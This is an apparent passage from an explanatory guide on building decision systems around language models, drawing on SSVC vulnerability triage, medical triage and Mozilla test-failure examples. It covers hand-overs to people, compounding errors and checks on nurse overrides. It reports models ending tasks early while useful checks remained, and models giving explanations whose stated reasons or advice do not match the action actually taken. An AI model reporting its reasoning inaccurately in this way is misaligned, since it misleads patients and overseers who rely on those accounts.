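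Sometimes an authority has already turned its priorities into a decision tree. Security teams, who can't repair every software flaw at once, can use one called Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and Carnegie Mellon University. An analyst judges whether attackers are exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much technical damage it would do, and how much it would harm the organisation's mission and people's wellbeing. The analyst then follows the tree to one of four actions, from "Track" (wait and watch) to "Act" (fix it now).

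In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) had four inexpensive models judge the inputs for 384 real flaws, then used code to apply the tree. They tried 12 prompt styles and three imaginary organisations: a power plant, a supermarket and a leisure centre. The table shows the best F1 score for each input. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model raises false alarms or misses cases.

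| Input | Best F1 score |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0.79 |
| Ease of automation | 0.66 |
| Technical impact | 0.65 |
| Mission and wellbeing | 0.43 |

The final instructions agreed poorly with the reference answers. For the high-risk organisation, agreement was 0.06 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three of the four models gave more overly urgent instructions than correct ones. The tree is meant to reserve urgent work for the few flaws that need it. The code applied that priority perfectly, but the inputs were inflated, so too many flaws were marked urgent.

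The models did worst on the input that the organisation could have supplied. The researchers described the organisation in the prompt, and the model had to rate how much harm the flaw would do there. A security team can instead rate this once for each of its systems and store the result, leaving only the technical facts to the model. The 0.43 figure is rough, because the reference dataset had no values for this input and the researchers made up stand-ins. The models were also old or cheap, and newer ones may be more accurate on the technical facts.

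### When to hand over to a person

Handing the decision to a person is a third action with its own loss, as Yamin and colleagues treated deferral in their diagnosis experiments. Vatsa and Eiers assign it a loss for failed software tests at Mozilla, where a failure may come from a real fault or from a test that fails at random. The loss is two hours of work for ignoring a real fault, one hour for withdrawing a harmless change, and a quarter of an hour for asking a person, whether or not the fault is real. Asking has the lowest expected loss when the probability of a real fault is between 0.125 (0.25/2) and 0.75 (1 − 0.25).

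That calculation treats the person as always right. Suppose a nurse's time costs half as much as an unnecessary trip and the ratio is 5:1. With a perfect nurse, the service should hand over every patient whose risk is between 10% and 50%, which includes ours. Now suppose the nurse misses one emergency in ten and sends in one in five of the others. The expected cost of handing over becomes

$$0.5 + 0.1 \times 5p + 0.2\,(1-p)$$

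and the range shrinks to between about 15% and 23%. At 30%, handing over costs 0.79 and sending him in costs 0.70, so the service should send him straight in. A hospital that leaves out its nurses' errors will hand over too many patients. The price of a nurse's time also rises on a busy night, which narrows the range further.

The evidence that pricing hand-overs improves results is weak. On the 169 Mozilla failures with complete records, the priced policy cost $14.16 per failure, while a simple rule of rerunning the test once and then asking a person cost $13.23. The difference was not statistically significant.

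There is better evidence for not leaving the hand-over decision to the model. Most of Qwen's failures with the phone customers, including 73 of 81 in the last test, came from handing over while useful checks remained. In the combined system, code blocked such a hand-over, listed the remaining checks and prompted the model to try again, up to three times per conversation. The system solved 69 of those 73 problems. A triage service could likewise block a hand-over until the model has asked about the main danger signs, but only when the delay is safe. Vatsa and Eiers send any situation their code doesn't recognise back to the model, but a hospital would do better to send it to a nurse.

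### Errors that multiply across steps

A chain of steps can do badly even if each step looks acceptable. If we treat F1 as the share of correct answers, which it isn't, and assume independent errors, the best scores in the software study would make all four inputs right only about 15% of the time, or 34% if the organisation supplied the fourth. Some errors don't change the tree's final instruction, since different inputs can lead to the same one, so the hospital or security team has to test the whole chain on real cases as well as each step. The easiest improvement is usually to remove a step when someone can reliably supply its answer.

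Errors also grow when one step passes on its best guess as if it were certain. Suppose a first model reads a patient's message and estimates a 70% chance that she takes no blood thinner. Her risk is 0.12 if she doesn't and 0.40 if she does. If the model passes on only "no blood thinner", the code uses 0.12 and keeps her at home at 5:1. The probability-weighted average of the two risks is about 0.20, which is above the threshold, so she should go in or at least answer a question about her medicines.

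For a single yes-or-no decision, that average is all the code needs. When one decision sets the conditions for another, the later step may need the full spread. Mishra (2026), in *YUKTI*, gives an example where passing on a single number made a later requirement look satisfied, while passing on the spread showed a 60% chance of violating it. This one example from a single-author preprint shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

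### A priority applied twice

A developer may set the same 5:1 ratio twice, in the instructions sent with every model call and as a threshold of 1/6 in the code. Suppose the model reacts to the instruction by multiplying the odds of an emergency by five. A patient with a true risk of 5% then gets a score of 21%, and the code sends her in. The service now acts on a threshold of 1/26, or a ratio of 25:1, although everyone who reads the settings sees 5:1.

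The evidence that this happens is indirect. The training study showed that including costs in the prompt shifts small models' probabilities, but it did not show in which direction, so applying the priority a second time could make a service more or less cautious. The two-model system could have the same problem, because its second model reads the costs while it estimates the probability. Training kept the shift small in that system, with probabilities within 0.04 of the single trained model's.

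The rule of keeping costs out of the probability question must therefore also apply to the standing instructions. A developer can check this by running the same practice cases with the ratio set to 1:1 and then to 20:1. The actions should change, but if the probabilities change by more than the usual variation between repeated answers, the ratio is affecting the estimate.

### Explanations that do not match the action

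The code may select "go to the emergency department now" while the model, asked to explain this kindly, writes that seeing a doctor tomorrow would also be fine. The patient acts on the text he reads, so he may follow the explanation instead of the code's decision. A subtler mismatch occurs when the explanation gives a reason that played no part in the decision. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a model on decisions alone improved its actions without a matching improvement in its probabilities, perhaps because it learned to choose actions without using them. If such a model chooses the action, an explanation that cites its probability may be false even when the advice is right.

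Computing the action in code removes the second problem, because the system records the real reason for the action. Code can fill in a fixed message with the probability, the ratio, the threshold and the advice. DecisionFlow similarly has the model write its explanation from the structured record after the choice, including why the runner-up lost. Fixed messages are less limiting than they sound, since code with no language model solved 90 of the 114 problems in the phone test.

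If the model writes the final text, a separate check can extract the advice from it and block the message when that advice differs from the computed action. Such checks are good but imperfect. The rules Vatsa and Eiers used to read conversations identified the type of problem in 1,717 of 1,721 cases, but correctly determined whether the problem was fixed on only 95.7% of turns. Fixed wording is therefore safer for the sentence that tells a patient where to go.

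### Overriding and rubber-stamping

A nurse who confirms every recommendation adds delay without improving safety, and one who overrides too freely undoes the hospital's priority. The hospital can tell which problem it has from patient outcomes, but not from the override rate alone. Suppose nurses keep 60 patients at home whom the service would have sent in. At 5:1, where a missed emergency counts as much as five unnecessary trips, that helps only if fewer than one in six of them, or 10, turn out to have an emergency. If four do, the nurses avoided 56 unnecessary trips and caused harm equal to 20, so they were adding information. If 15 do, they avoided 45 trips and caused harm equal to 75. Sending patients in against the advice helps only if more than one in six of them turn out to have an emergency.

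To detect rubber-stamping, the hospital can hide the recommendation in a random share of the cases handed to nurses until the nurse has recorded a decision. If nurses agree with the service 98% of the time when they see its advice first and 80% when they don't, the advice is changing about 18 decisions in every 100. Some of those changes may be improvements, which the hospital can again check by looking at outcomes.

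*From Text to Trust* (2025) describes a system that picks the model-written analysis most likely to move a person towards a target decision, and stops when another would not help. This could save a nurse some reading. But a nurse who sees only arguments chosen to produce agreement is a poor safeguard against a wrong target. For hand-overs, the service should therefore also show the facts and the strongest reason against its advice.
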